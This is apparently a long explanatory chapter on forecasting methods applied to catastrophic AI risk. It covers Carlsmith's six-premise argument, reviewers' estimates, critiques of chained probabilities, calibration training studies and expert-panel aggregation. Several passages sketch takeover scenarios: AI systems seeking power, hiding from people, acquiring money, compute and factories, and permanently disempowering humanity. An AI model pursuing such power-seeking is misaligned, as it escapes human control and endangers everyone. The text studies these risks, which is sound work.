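A chain of premises can cover those last steps. The forecaster assumes that the listed steps describe the main route to the event, and estimates the probability of each one given that all the earlier ones have happened. Carlsmith built a chain of six premises for the claim that AI systems seeking power will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. By existential catastrophe he means, roughly, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. The systems he considers outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science or persuasion, make plans, and understand what gaining power over people would let them do.

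Open Philanthropy, the funder where Carlsmith worked, asked for reviews of the report, and twelve reviewers published overall estimates. Half gave 2% or less. The lowest estimate, from the philosopher David Thorstad, was 0.00002%, and the highest, from the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, was over 77%. The forecasting company Good Judgment later asked superforecasters about the same premises. The table includes their medians and the figures of Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the more worried reviewers.

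| Premise, given the ones above it | Carlsmith | Thorstad | Kokotajlo | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 75% | 77% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 20% | 90% | 90% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 0.1% | 75% | 58% |
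| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 30% | 90% | 25% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 0.5% | 95% | 5% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 98% | 98% | 40% |
| Product of the six | 5.1% | 0.00002% | 44% | 0.2% |
| Overall estimate given | about 5% | 0.00002% | 65% | 1% |

Thorstad was more confident than Carlsmith that the technology would become possible. If he had accepted Carlsmith's 40% for the third and fifth premises and kept his other figures, his total would have been 0.7%, tens of thousands of times higher than it was. He doubted that humanity could permanently lose power, and wanted a stronger argument that AI systems with many different goals would all have reason to seek power. The superforecasters gave higher figures than Carlsmith for the first three premises and much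 lower ones for the rest.

Carlsmith gave specific reasons for his estimates, which a critic can answer. He left a 20% chance that incentives would be weak, because collections of specialised systems might do the same work. On the fourth premise, he expected smaller accidents to serve as warnings. On the fifth, he pointed out that $1 trillion of damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far less severe than the end of human control.

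Carlsmith asked readers to treat his numbers as tentative. When he used optimistic and pessimistic figures for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to 40%, and his own best guess varied between 1% and 10% with his mood. In a short note in May 2022, he raised his overall estimate to more than 10% but gave no new figures for the premises, so readers can't tell which ones he had come to find more likely.

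### The multiple-stage objection

Six premises at 80% each multiply to 26%, and six at 50% multiply to 1.6%. A sceptic can therefore make almost any event look improbable by listing enough steps, if the audience is reluctant to give any step a very high probability. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example is an August 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance at each stage and a 2% chance of winning the nomination. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of the stages. By Silver's figures, he had a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets put it at 74%.

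Yudkowsky thinks people who build such chains tend to prefer middling probabilities and to leave out other routes to the same result. Most importantly, he thinks they don't adjust the probabilities of later steps enough when they assume the earlier ones have happened. Suppose, for example, that a candidate must pass six stages. There is a 50% chance that his support is solid, which gives him a 90% chance of passing each stage, and a 50% chance that it is fragile, which gives him a 10% chance. Each stage considered alone has a 50% chance, and multiplying the six together gives 1.6%. The correct total is 0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.1⁶, or about 27%, because a candidate who passes the first stage or two almost certainly has solid support. A careful forecaster who assumes at each stage that the candidate has passed the earlier ones would give the first stage 50%, the second 82% and each of the others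 about 90%.

Trump's nomination alone doesn't prove that Silver reasoned badly, since events with a 2% probability sometimes happen, and Yudkowsky picked the example after the forecast had gone wrong. Yudkowsky also attacked a long chain by the blogger Jeff Kaufman about cryonics, which means freezing bodies in the hope of later revival. In a reply printed with Yudkowsky's post, Kaufman said his probabilities already assumed success at the earlier steps, and he knew of no other route nearly as likely. He wanted more examples before anyone called the method a fallacy. A former participant in the Good Judgment Project added that its top forecasters used such chains all the time. The objection therefore works best as a list of mistakes to look for in a particular chain.

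Other routes may explain part of the gap between Kokotajlo's product of 44% and his overall estimate of 65%, since reviewers did not have to derive their totals from the premises. Another reviewer, Eli Lifland, gave 30% for Carlsmith's chain and 35–40% for existential catastrophe from AI by any route. Carlsmith himself would have added a percentage point or two for power-seeking that didn't fit his premises. (The superforecasters' gap is harder to interpret, because the medians of six separate answers need not multiply to the median total.)

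Multiplying probabilities along a chain of steps can also exaggerate a danger. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares calls Carlsmith's 5% estimate much too low, and he thinks survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right. If it needs six things with an 80% chance each, survival has a 26% chance and catastrophe 74%. *What are the odds?* (2025) shows that the total can change even when the forecaster has no new evidence. Four safeguards with a 50% chance of failing each give a 6.25% chance that all of them fail. But suppose the last safeguard's 50% chance of working is split equally between two ways it could work, and one of them is impossible if an earlier safeguard has failed. After such a failure, the last safeguard has a 75% chance of failing too, which raises the total to 9.4%. A forecaster who writes 50% to mean "no idea" therefore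 gets an answer that depends on how they happened to divide the problem into steps.

Presenting the whole argument as a story avoids multiplying probabilities, but a vivid story can hide weak steps. A story in which an AI system robs a bank, hires people to build weapons and then seizes power becomes more believable with each added detail, even though the detail can only make it less probable. Carlsmith warns that an argument with very few premises can also hide steps. Under his fifth premise alone, a system might have to stay hidden, obtain money and computing power, and gain control of factories or workers while people tried to stop it. He admitted that the whole picture felt to him like "a very specific way things could go", and that such visions are generally wrong.

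To check for such effects, Carlsmith also wrote a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%. He doubted that its agreement with the six-premise estimate meant much, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six.

### When the premises are themselves uncertain

Forecasters are rarely sure of the probabilities they multiply. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates argues that accounting for this uncertainty makes the risk look much lower. Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk about a version of Carlsmith's chain that assumes AGI is invented. A computer picked one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiplied the answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. A single very low answer makes the product low, and high answers for other steps can't offset it because no answer can exceed 100%. About half of the simulated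 products were therefore below 3%, and Bates's headline estimate was 1.6%.

The 1.6% is a geometric mean of odds. To get it, Bates in effect multiplied the odds from all 5,000 runs, took the 5,000th root and converted the result back into a probability. The ordinary average of the same totals is about 9.6%. Several readers objected that someone unsure which of several risk levels is true should use the ordinary average. If you think the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 20%, your probability of catastrophe is about 10%, whereas the geometric mean of the odds gives 1.6%. In Bates's results, about 5% of the simulated totals were at least 50%, and these alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to the overall risk, which is already more than 1.6%. The geometric mean may still be useful for the separate problem of combining forecasts from different people.

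Readers also objected to picking each step's answer separately, as if a person's answers to different steps were unrelated. If one forecaster gives all six steps 10% and another gives them all 99%, their totals are one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. If we instead pick at random between the two at every step, the average total is only 2.6%. When Bates kept each respondent's answers together, the ordinary average rose from 9.6% to 17.3%, and the geometric mean from 1.6% to 2.3%. The headline figure also depended on extreme answers, since dropping the highest and lowest tenth for each step raised it to about 7%.

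So the uncertainty doesn't justify a figure as low as 1.6%, but Bates is right that an average can hide important differences. If the true risk is probably very low but might be very high, finding out which before choosing a policy is very useful. In the simulations, one of the most informative steps was whether people could contain an AI system trying to take over.

### Reconciling a base rate with a causal argument

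A forecaster often ends up with a low base rate and a causal argument for something much higher. For intelligence analysts in this position, Jackisch (2026), in *From Outside View to Intelligence Estimate*, proposes treating the base rate as an anchor and the causal estimate as a proposed departure from it. How far to move depends on the analyst's confidence, which should reflect the amount and quality of the evidence, the analyst's expertise and how predictable the subject is. Write b for the base rate, c for the causal estimate and w for a weight between 0 and 1. A simple version of the rule is then

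final estimate = b + w(c − b)

The weight can be read as the probability that the causal argument is the better guide to this case. Combined with the precautions above, this gives a procedure:

1. Choose at least two comparison classes and write down a base rate from each before working through the causal argument.
2. Build the chain, imagining at each step a world in which the earlier steps have happened, and add something for routes that the chain leaves out.
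3. Estimate the conclusion directly, and build a second chain for the good outcome. If the totals disagree, revise them until they agree.
4. Find the step that accounts for most of the gap between the chain and the base rate, and ask what evidence about this case the comparison class lacks.
5. Choose w, calculate the final estimate and publish b, c and w with it.

Carlsmith's first premise is that the technology will be possible by 2070, and he gave it a 65% chance. Davidson's central estimate for AGI was only 20% by 2100. AGI is probably the harder milestone, but as a rough example we can still use 20% as the base rate. With w at 0.5, the premise's probability drops to 42.5% and Carlsmith's total drops from 5.1% to 3.4%. With w at 0.9, the total is 4.8%. Even a large disagreement about the base rate therefore changes this total much less than the reviewers' disagreements about the later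 premises.

Carlsmith's 65% drew on other investigations at Open Philanthropy, where Davidson's report also appeared, so it may already reflect the base rate. If it does, moving it towards 20% would count the same evidence twice. The right weight also changes over time. In 1956 a forecaster had little to go on except comparison classes, but there are now seventy years of AI research to examine, which justifies a higher w.

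## Training forecasters to be calibrated

Carlsmith's 65% and Davidson's first-trial probability were both judgments. Multiplying such numbers makes sense only if the people supplying them are well calibrated. Most untrained people aren't, usually because they are too sure of their answers. They can correct part of the error in a few hours by practising on questions with known answers. It is much less clear whether the improvement carries over to forecasts about technologies that nobody has built.

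### A training session

In *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, Kelly and Mandel tested a commercial course that follows the usual pattern. Over three to four hours, trainees take six tests totaling 200 general-knowledge questions. Half are true-or-false statements, such as "Mars is farther away from Earth than Venus", and trainees give an answer and a confidence between 50% (a pure guess) and 100%. The other half ask for a number, such as the year of Shakespeare's birth, and trainees give a range that should have a 90% chance of containing it. After each test, trainees see the correct answers, compare the share they got right with the share their confidence implied, and adjust before the next test.

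Few people can feel the difference between being 70% and 90% sure, but the equivalent-bet test helps. Suppose a trainee is asked for a range that is 90% likely to contain Shakespeare's birth year, and answers 1550 to 1580. The trainee then imagines choosing between two bets with the same prize, one that pays if the range contains the right year and one that pays if a spinning wheel stops in a zone covering 90% of its edge. A trainee who prefers the wheel is less than 90% sure and should widen the range, while one who prefers to bet on the range should narrow it, until the two bets seem equally good. For a true-or-false answer given with 70% confidence, the winning zone covers 70% of the wheel. Most people prefer the wheel at first but then don't widen their ranges enough, so the course tells them to start with an extremely wide range and narrow it.

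Trainees also learn to argue against their own answers by assuming that an answer turned out to be wrong and explaining how that could have happened. Someone who expects AI agents to keep failing at month-long tasks until the end of 2028 would imagine reading in January 2029 that one had succeeded, and write down the likeliest reason. The evidence that this helps is mixed. Kelly and Mandel cite several studies in favour of looking for reasons one might be wrong, but add that asking people to consider alternatives to their best guess has had little support.

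The table gives invented results for 100 true-or-false questions.

| Stated confidence | Questions | Right answers expected | Right answers | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 11 | 55% |
| 60% | 20 | 12 | 11 | 55% |
| 70% | 20 | 14 | 13 | 65% |
| 80% | 20 | 16 | 13 | 65% |
| 90% | 20 | 18 | 14 | 70% |
| All | 100 | 70 | 62 | 62% |

This trainee's average confidence was 70% and the hit rate was 62%, so the trainee was overconfident by 8 percentage points. Most of the damage is in the last two rows. The 90% answers have an average Brier score of 0.25, exactly what the trainee would have got by answering 50% every time. If the trainee had said 70% instead, the score would have been 0.21. The obvious adjustment is to say 70% next time a feeling of 90% comes up. (Organisers can also make such corrections themselves, by formula, after collecting the answers.)

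Some of the gaps between trainees' confidence and their accuracy could be bad luck. If a perfectly calibrated person answered 20 questions with 90% confidence, they would get 14 or fewer right only about 1% of the time. With 80% confidence, they would get 13 or fewer right about 9% of the time. Trainees therefore need to answer many questions to measure their calibration, and far more to check it near 0% or 100%.

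### What people learn from feedback

*Calibration of probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1982) reviewed the research up to 1980, most of which found overconfidence. Weather forecasters, who find out within a day or so whether they were right, were the best-known exception. When Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked Harvard MBA students for ranges that should have a 98% chance of containing the answer, the students' ranges missed it 41% of the time instead of 2%. After a round of feedback, they still missed it 23% of the time.

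More feedback doesn't necessarily help much. In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave people detailed feedback after each of 11 sessions of 200 questions. Almost all the learning followed the first round of feedback, and a three-session version produced the same pattern. In *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, Benson and Önkal (1992) had people make 55 forecasts in each of four sessions. The gain from calibration feedback again came in one step, between the second and third sessions. This sudden improvement suggests people learn a simple correction, like saying 70% when they feel 90% sure, rather than a better sense of what they know.

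Kelly and Mandel's results support the same conclusion. They gave 70 Canadian intelligence analysts 40 questions about city populations before the course and another 40 after it. The analysts' ranges were too narrow before the course and better calibrated afterward. On true-or-false questions, however, the analysts were already underconfident, and the course made them more so. Improvement on one kind of question was uncorrelated with improvement on the other. The study had no untrained comparison group, but the simplest explanation is that the course taught everyone to be less confident, whether or not they needed to be.

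Training people to be less confident can raise their estimates of catastrophic risk. Being less confident means moving towards 50%, so someone who thought a disaster had a 0.1% chance might now say 1%, which is ten times the risk. Depending on the person, this could be a correction or a new mistake, and we can't tell which from a trivia test.

Calibration is also separate from knowledge of the subject. When researchers gave one group feedback on its calibration, it became less overconfident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Another group, which learned about the subject instead, got better at telling them apart but became more overconfident. A specialist in AI or biology may therefore need calibration training as much as anyone else.

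### The Good Judgment Project's experiments

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years of the Good Judgment Project, which tested training on real events. The researchers randomly assigned volunteers to receive training or not, and to work alone or in an online team. About 1,600 people took part in these conditions in the first year and 940 in the second. They forecast 199 outcomes, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would lose office before 2012, and could update their forecasts until each question closed.

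The training took about 45 minutes, and later versions took no more than an hour. It taught forecasters to start from comparison classes, follow trends, average different opinions, use statistical models and watch for common biases. One exercise in the second year was about whether the Saudi monarchy would survive until March 2013. Trainees began with a 90% survival rate for long-lived autocracies. They then supposed that the king had a 25% chance of dying, and that the regime had a 20% chance of collapsing if he did and 10% if he didn't. The total risk of collapse is 0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 10% = 12.5%, close to the 10% implied by the survival rate. The module also asked trainees whether they gave higher probabilities to events they thought society should worry about, and told them not to. At the end they took a 30-question trivia test and saw their calibration.

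Among people who worked alone, the trained group's Brier scores were better than the untrained group's by 10% in the first year, 12% in the second, 6% in the third and 7% in the fourth. Each group had roughly 100 to 200 members. In the fourth year, trained forecasters could mark which principles they had used. Forecasts made with comparison classes were more accurate, but forecasts made with the module's advice on political analysis were not. Forecasters chose when to use each principle, so this is only weak evidence about which parts of the training worked.

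### Training, teams, practice and selection

The table gives average Brier scores from the second year for questions that stayed open for at least a month. Mellers and colleagues use the two-part formula, which gives a score of 0.5 for answering 50% to a yes-or-no question.

| Condition | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
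| Team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecaster teams | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the middle two weeks, training improved scores by 0.03 to 0.04 and teamwork by 0.07 to 0.08. Superforecasters did better than trained teams by a further 0.09. Some people in the untrained group had received a different kind of training the year before, which probably made the effect of training look smaller than it was.

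We can't tell how much of the superforecasters' lead came from selecting talented people and how much came from their teammates and effort. The project put the 60 best performers of the first year into five elite teams, so they worked only with other top performers. They also made an average of 7.8 predictions per question, compared with 1.6 in regular teams.

Training had a clearer effect on confidence. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, analysed 494,552 forecasts from 2,860 people over three years, leaving out the superforecasters. They compared the probability people gave to their favoured outcome with how often that outcome happened (the hit rate). Among people working alone, the untrained were overconfident by 4.3 percentage points and the trained by 2.0. In teams, the untrained were overconfident by 2.8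 points and the trained by 0.7. For people working alone, training lowered average confidence from 64.9% to 63.5% and raised the hit rate from 60.7% to 61.5%, so nearly two-thirds of the reduction in overconfidence came from lower confidence. The benefit lasted the whole forecasting year. Forecasters were still wrong 16% of the time when they said they were 100% certain.

Moore and colleagues found that people with three years of practice in the tournament were no better calibrated than people in their first year, although all of them saw their scores regularly. Forecasters who updated their forecasts on each question more often were more accurate, but they chose how hard to work, and more motivated people may be better forecasters however often they update.

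Good habits can also lead to a bad score on a single question. In autumn 2011, the project asked whether a clash involving government forces would kill someone in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters started from a base rate of about 20% and lowered it as the weeks passed without incident. In December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44, worse than untrained people working alone, who scored 1.31.

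### Did training really improve forecasting?

Forecasters in the tournament chose which questions to answer and when. Hauenstein and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting* that this could make people look more skilled than they were, because they could pick easy questions or wait until the answer was nearly obvious. They reanalysed the data with a model that estimates forecasting ability separately from these choices. In the best-fitting models, the benefits of training and teams shrank or disappeared, and in some cases both made forecasters worse.

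In *Adversarial Collaboration on the Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training*, Mellers replies that knowing which questions to answer and when is part of being a good forecaster. The original analysis had also dealt with some of the problem by comparing people's scores within each question, and the effects of training and teams remained after the researchers allowed for when people forecast and how often they updated. Mellers has proposed an experiment with her critics in which everyone answers the same questions in the same period.

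For a long-lived forecasting platform, Mellers has a good case. But a panel on catastrophic risk usually gives everyone the same questions at the same time, about events decades away, so nobody can benefit from choosing easy questions or waiting for news. If the gains from training came from those two practices, training would help the panel little.

A narrower analysis, Karimi Motahhar and Gruca's *How does training reduce miscalibration?*, also found limited effects. It covered the initial forecasts of 307 people in the first year, 137 of whom were trained. Untrained people's forecasts were too extreme, and training reduced this, but the effect was only marginally significant. People also tended to overestimate the probability of the outcomes they were asked about, and training did not significantly change that.

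### Finding good forecasters quickly

If training adds only a little, organisers might do better to choose people who already forecast well. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) followed 743 participants in the tournament and found that their accuracy was surprisingly consistent over two years. Cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness predicted accuracy, as did training and teamwork. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, also found that intelligence consistently predicted accuracy.

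A forecasting record takes months or years to build, so researchers have developed short tests to reduce the wait. In *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency*, Setti, Feuerstahler and colleagues use item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing that estimate a person's skill and a question's difficulty separately. This lets researchers compare people who answered different questions. Newer adaptive tests need fewer cognitive tasks because they select the ones that reveal most about forecasters at a given skill level. Researchers can check any of these tests only against forecasts that have already resolved, which leaves open whether people who do well on those forecasts also make better long-run ones.

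### From trivia to technologies decades away

The evidence that calibration training transfers to other tasks is weaker when those tasks are less like the training. In Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's experiments, training on general knowledge produced modest gains on several related tasks and none on two others. The analysts' course didn't work equally well on true-or-false questions and ranges, even when both were about the same cities. If we accept the original analysis, the Good Judgment Project's short training module improved forecasts of world politics over a year. But the module taught base rates and averaging as well as calibration, so nobody can say how much of the gain came from the trivia test.

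Some evidence also comes from training people to make forecasts in their own fields. Before training, when geologists at Royal Dutch Shell gave sites a 40% chance of oil, fewer than 20% of the wells found any. The company trained them on old cases with the outcomes removed, and afterwards about three in ten of their 30% forecasts came true. In 1997, the consultant Douglas Hubbard trained 16 technology analysts, who were then close to perfectly calibrated on 20 predictions about their industry for the next five months. A comparison group of 16 untrained clients was very overconfident, but Hubbard didn't assign people to the groups at random, and his firm sells the training.

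No experiment appears to have tested whether calibration training improves forecasts about unprecedented technologies decades away. A trial that began in 2011 with questions about 2041 would still have 15 years to run. The nearest evidence is discouraging. According to Moore and colleagues, the political experts in psychologist Philip Tetlock's earlier study were overconfident by 12 points on average, and by more than 20 on long-term questions in their own fields. Those experts had no training or prompt feedback, so trained ones might have done better.

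The tournament's questions also differed from long-run forecasts of catastrophe. They stayed open for 114 days on average, and the organisers tried to leave out events with a chance below 10% or above 90%, which is where most forecasts of extinction fall. Long-run forecasts also tend to depend on one another. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) argues that without feedback on outcomes, forecasters should expect to be calibrated only if the events are independent. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance to each of ten events that will all happen if AGI arrives by 2050 and won't happen otherwise. The hit rate will be either 0% or 100%, so the forecaster will look badly miscalibrated even if 50% was the best possible estimate.

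An organiser can still make the practice more relevant by following Shell's example. Members of an AI panel could forecast benchmark scores or chip sales a few months ahead, or work through old cases whose outcomes they don't know. If only 70% of a member's "90%" forecasts about next year's AI systems come true, the organiser has good reason to doubt that member's 90% for 2050. A good result is less informative, because someone can be well calibrated about next year and still badly wrong about 2050.

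## Running an expert panel and combining its answers

Well-calibrated specialists can still give very different probabilities for the same event. The organiser of a panel therefore needs rules for choosing members, deciding how much they see of each other's answers, and combining their estimates into one. In structured expert elicitation, the organiser fixes these rules before anyone answers. Otherwise the organiser could easily pick a formula that gives the result they want. For example, the five estimates discussed below combine to 1%, 1.5% or 6.3%, depending on the formula.

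### Four protocols

In an ordinary meeting, junior members may defer to a famous colleague, and people who have defended a number aloud find it hard to give up. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method to remove these pressures. Panel members answer privately, the organiser sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and reasons, and members answer again. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) lists repeated rounds, anonymous feedback and controlled interaction as the method's core principles. The drawback is that members can't question one another. Someone who sees that most others said 5% may move towards 5% without learning anything, so agreement in the last round is only weak evidence of accuracy.

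Averaging can also produce a probability that nobody on the panel believes. If half the members think a technology is impossible and the other half think it almost certain, the mean is about 50%. The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), by the statisticians Anthony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley, addresses this problem by having the panel agree on an answer. Members study a dossier of evidence and privately give a plausible range, a median and quartiles. A facilitator then shows everyone's answers as curves and asks members to explain the differences. The group then agrees on one curve, which should represent what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion. The reasons behind the final answer are usually clear, but the result depends heavily on the facilitator, and having to agree brings back some of the social pressure that Delphi removes.

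The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) has panel members discuss a question but doesn't require them to agree. Members study the question and answer privately, discuss their answers, and then answer again privately. The organiser combines the second answers with a formula. The discussion is meant to expose misread questions and missing evidence, and the private second round lets a member keep an unpopular view.

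A panel can follow any of these procedures carefully and still consist of people who are bad at estimating. The mathematician Roger Cooke designed his classical model to deal with this problem. Panel members also answer test questions whose answers the organiser knows, and the estimates of those who do well get more weight. Organisers can combine the protocols, for example by running an IDEA panel and weighting its second estimates with Cooke's formula.

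### From the invitation to the second estimate

Choosing members by reputation is a poor way to find accurate ones. Cooke writes in *Resources*, the magazine of Resources for the Future, that good forecasting doesn't correlate with citations or status. A panel on catastrophic risk also needs people who know different parts of the argument, because a specialist in AI models may know little about how criminals choose their targets. The organiser should invite known sceptics as well as worried specialists, and report how many people declined. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), the organisers approached 43 cybersecurity experts. Nine took part, and the other 34 might have given different answers.

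Before the first estimate, everyone should get the same evidence pack, with the exact question, its resolution criteria, base rates and the closest past cases. Otherwise members may disagree only because they have read different things. But errors in the pack can mislead them. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested whether one of the experts reviewing their background figures would notice false ones. They secretly falsified three of the 12 probabilities and the reasons given for them, and the reviewer objected to all three. This is reassuring, but the test involved only one person, in a field with plenty of data. Panel members may also ignore the pack. In the cybersecurity panel, one expert was asked how far AI would raise a figure and gave an answer three times lower than the starting figure.

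Members then make their first estimates without seeing anyone else's. IDEA uses four questions for each quantity:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, as a percentage, that the true value lies between your lowest and highest?

Thinking about the extremes first discourages people from settling on a best guess and adding a narrow margin. The last question lets members choose their own confidence level instead of aiming for exactly 90%. The organiser can then convert the ranges to a common level. Suppose a member estimates that 2% to 10% of attacks will succeed, with a best guess of 5% and 60% confidence. To get an 80% range, the organiser can multiply the distance from the best guess to each end by 80/60, which gives about 1% to 12%. When the question is about a single event, such as whether a catastrophe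 will happen by 2050, the range shows how far the member thinks more evidence could move the estimate.

The discussion should start with the questions on which members differ most. In the cybersecurity study, superforecasters ran an online workshop and pressed the experts on their reasons. After the discussion, members should answer again in private and write down what changed their minds. If a member moves from 20% to 5% because a colleague pointed out a safeguard, readers can check whether the safeguard exists. A member who moves towards the group's answer without giving a reason may only be deferring to the others.

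### How Cooke's method sets the weights

Suppose the organiser has 20 test questions, such as last year's losses from ransomware in a particular country. For each question, members give a low value that they think the true answer has a 5% chance of falling below, a median, and a high value that they think it has a 5% chance of exceeding. These three values divide the possible answers into four bins. For a calibrated member, the bins should contain about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers, or 1, 9, 9 and 1 of the 20.

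The calibration score measures how surprising a member's counts would be if the member were perfectly calibrated. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out the formula. Write N for the number of questions, p for the expected share of answers in a bin and s for the actual share. Then

T = 2N × the sum over the four bins of s·ln(s/p)

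calibration score = the chance that a perfectly calibrated member would get a T at least this large

When the shares match exactly, T is zero and the score is 1. For larger values of T, the organiser looks up the chance in a standard table of the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

The information score rewards narrow ranges. For each test question, the organiser takes an interval that contains the true answer and every value any member gave, and extends it by 10% on each side. Write r for the share of this interval that a bin covers. Then

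information on one question = the sum over the four bins of p·ln(p/r)

and the member's score is the average over all the questions. If the interval runs from 0 to 100 and a member answers 20, 30 and 50, the information is 0.86. A member who answers 25, 30 and 40, a range half as wide, gets 1.46.

Each member's weight is proportional to their calibration score times their information score, but members whose calibration score is below a cut-off get no weight. The table shows invented results for three members, with a cut-off of 0.05.

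| Member | True answers in each bin | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1 | – | – | – |
| A | 2, 8, 9, 1 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 82% |
| B | 3, 7, 7, 3 | 0.10 | 1.46 | 0.15 | 18% |
| C | 4, 6, 6, 4 | 0.006 | 2.10 | 0.01 | 0% |

C's ranges are the narrowest, but 8 of the 20 true answers fall outside them, when a calibrated member would expect 2. C is more than twice as informative as A, but A's calibration score is more than 100 times C's, so members can't gain much by giving narrow ranges that often miss. Suppose A, B and C put the probability of a catastrophe at 2%, 10% and 30%. Equal weights give a combined probability of 14%, and Cooke's weights give 3.4%.

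Cooke's procedure treats the combined panel as one more expert, scores it on the test questions and sets the cut-off at the value that gives the highest score, rather than at a fixed 0.05. This often leaves one or two people with nearly all the weight.

### Do the weights improve the answers?

Cooke's method depends on some panelists being much better calibrated than others. Most panels need at least its calibration check. Colson and Cooke, in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, report that in 33 applications from 2006 to early 2015, fewer than a third of the experts were statistically accurate.

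Early comparisons made Cooke's weights look better than they were. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes one where they beat equal weights in 44 of 45 cases. But that comparison used Cooke's own scores to judge the results, on the same test questions that had set the weights, so it didn't test how well the weights work on new questions.

Cross-validation avoids the second problem. Researchers set the weights with some of the test questions and score the panel on the rest. According to Resources' *Respectability looming for expert judgment*, Eggstaff and colleagues developed this check for the database of classical-model studies in 2014. Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 32 of the 33 later studies when the same questions were used to set and test the weights, and in 26 when 80% of the questions set the weights and the other 20% tested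 them. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of 26 or more wins would be about one in 1,000. Cooke's weights won because they produced narrower ranges, while the equally weighted panels were better calibrated on the new questions. Researchers still compared the methods using Cooke's measure, which multiplies a score for calibration by one for narrowness, so someone who cares mostly about calibration could reasonably prefer equal weights.

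A simpler test is the accuracy of the central estimate. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) compared ways of producing that estimate, using data from 530 experts and 580 test questions. Combining the experts' whole distributions with equal weights and taking the median of the result improved accuracy by 46% over an equally weighted combination of their medians. Weighting the distributions by the experts' performance instead raised the improvement to 65%. So about 70% of the gain came from asking for ranges and using them, which any panel can do without test questions.

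Calleo found a similar pattern in simulated panels. On new questions, Cooke's weights without a cut-off reduced the panel's error by 13–19% compared with equal weights. With the optimised cut-off, the gain was small or absent. Relying on one or two members is risky if they did well on the test questions partly by luck.

Critics also object that the calibration score is not a proper scoring rule, so it may not reward honest answers. The score also depends on the number of questions. Member B's ranges contain 70% of the true answers, which gives a calibration score of 0.10 on 20 questions but would give 0.006 on 40 questions with the same pattern. The lower score makes sense as a measure of evidence, because 40 questions are better than 20 at revealing a fault, but it makes less sense as a weight, since B is no worse at estimating than before.

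Calleo mainly criticizes the formula for treating the test questions as unrelated. In one study of political violence, eight of the 21 questions asked for the number of terrorist attacks in 2016, each in a different region. An unexpected rise in attacks everywhere that year could make even a well-calibrated expert miss all eight. In Calleo's simulations, up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts scored below 0.05 when the questions were related, although only 5% should have scored that low. In the violence study, all 15 experts who were scored had calibration scores below 0.001, yet one received 98% of the weight. Calleo still found the panel poorly calibrated after correcting for the related questions.

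The weights themselves are uncertain too. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) notes that equal weights avoid this problem. They also save work, and Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, call Cooke's method "fairly demanding". The evidence supports using it when an organiser has many varied, relevant test questions. With only a handful, it is safer to combine everyone's distributions equally and publish the test scores next to the result. (Researchers have also tried Cooke's weights on panels of language models, as in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026).)

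### Test questions for a technology that does not exist

An organiser can't test experts on the accident rate of a machine that hasn't been built, but can test the kinds of judgment that the forecast requires. *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019) forecast prices before Britain left the European Union, when no country had left before. It asked experts test questions about past changes in food prices and used the answers to weight their forecasts for each Brexit scenario. The test questions and the forecasts both required experts to judge how much prices move, although leaving the union could have affected prices in ways that the past data didn't show.

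An argument about AI and catastrophe needs test questions for each part. The table gives some examples.

| Part of the argument | Possible test question |
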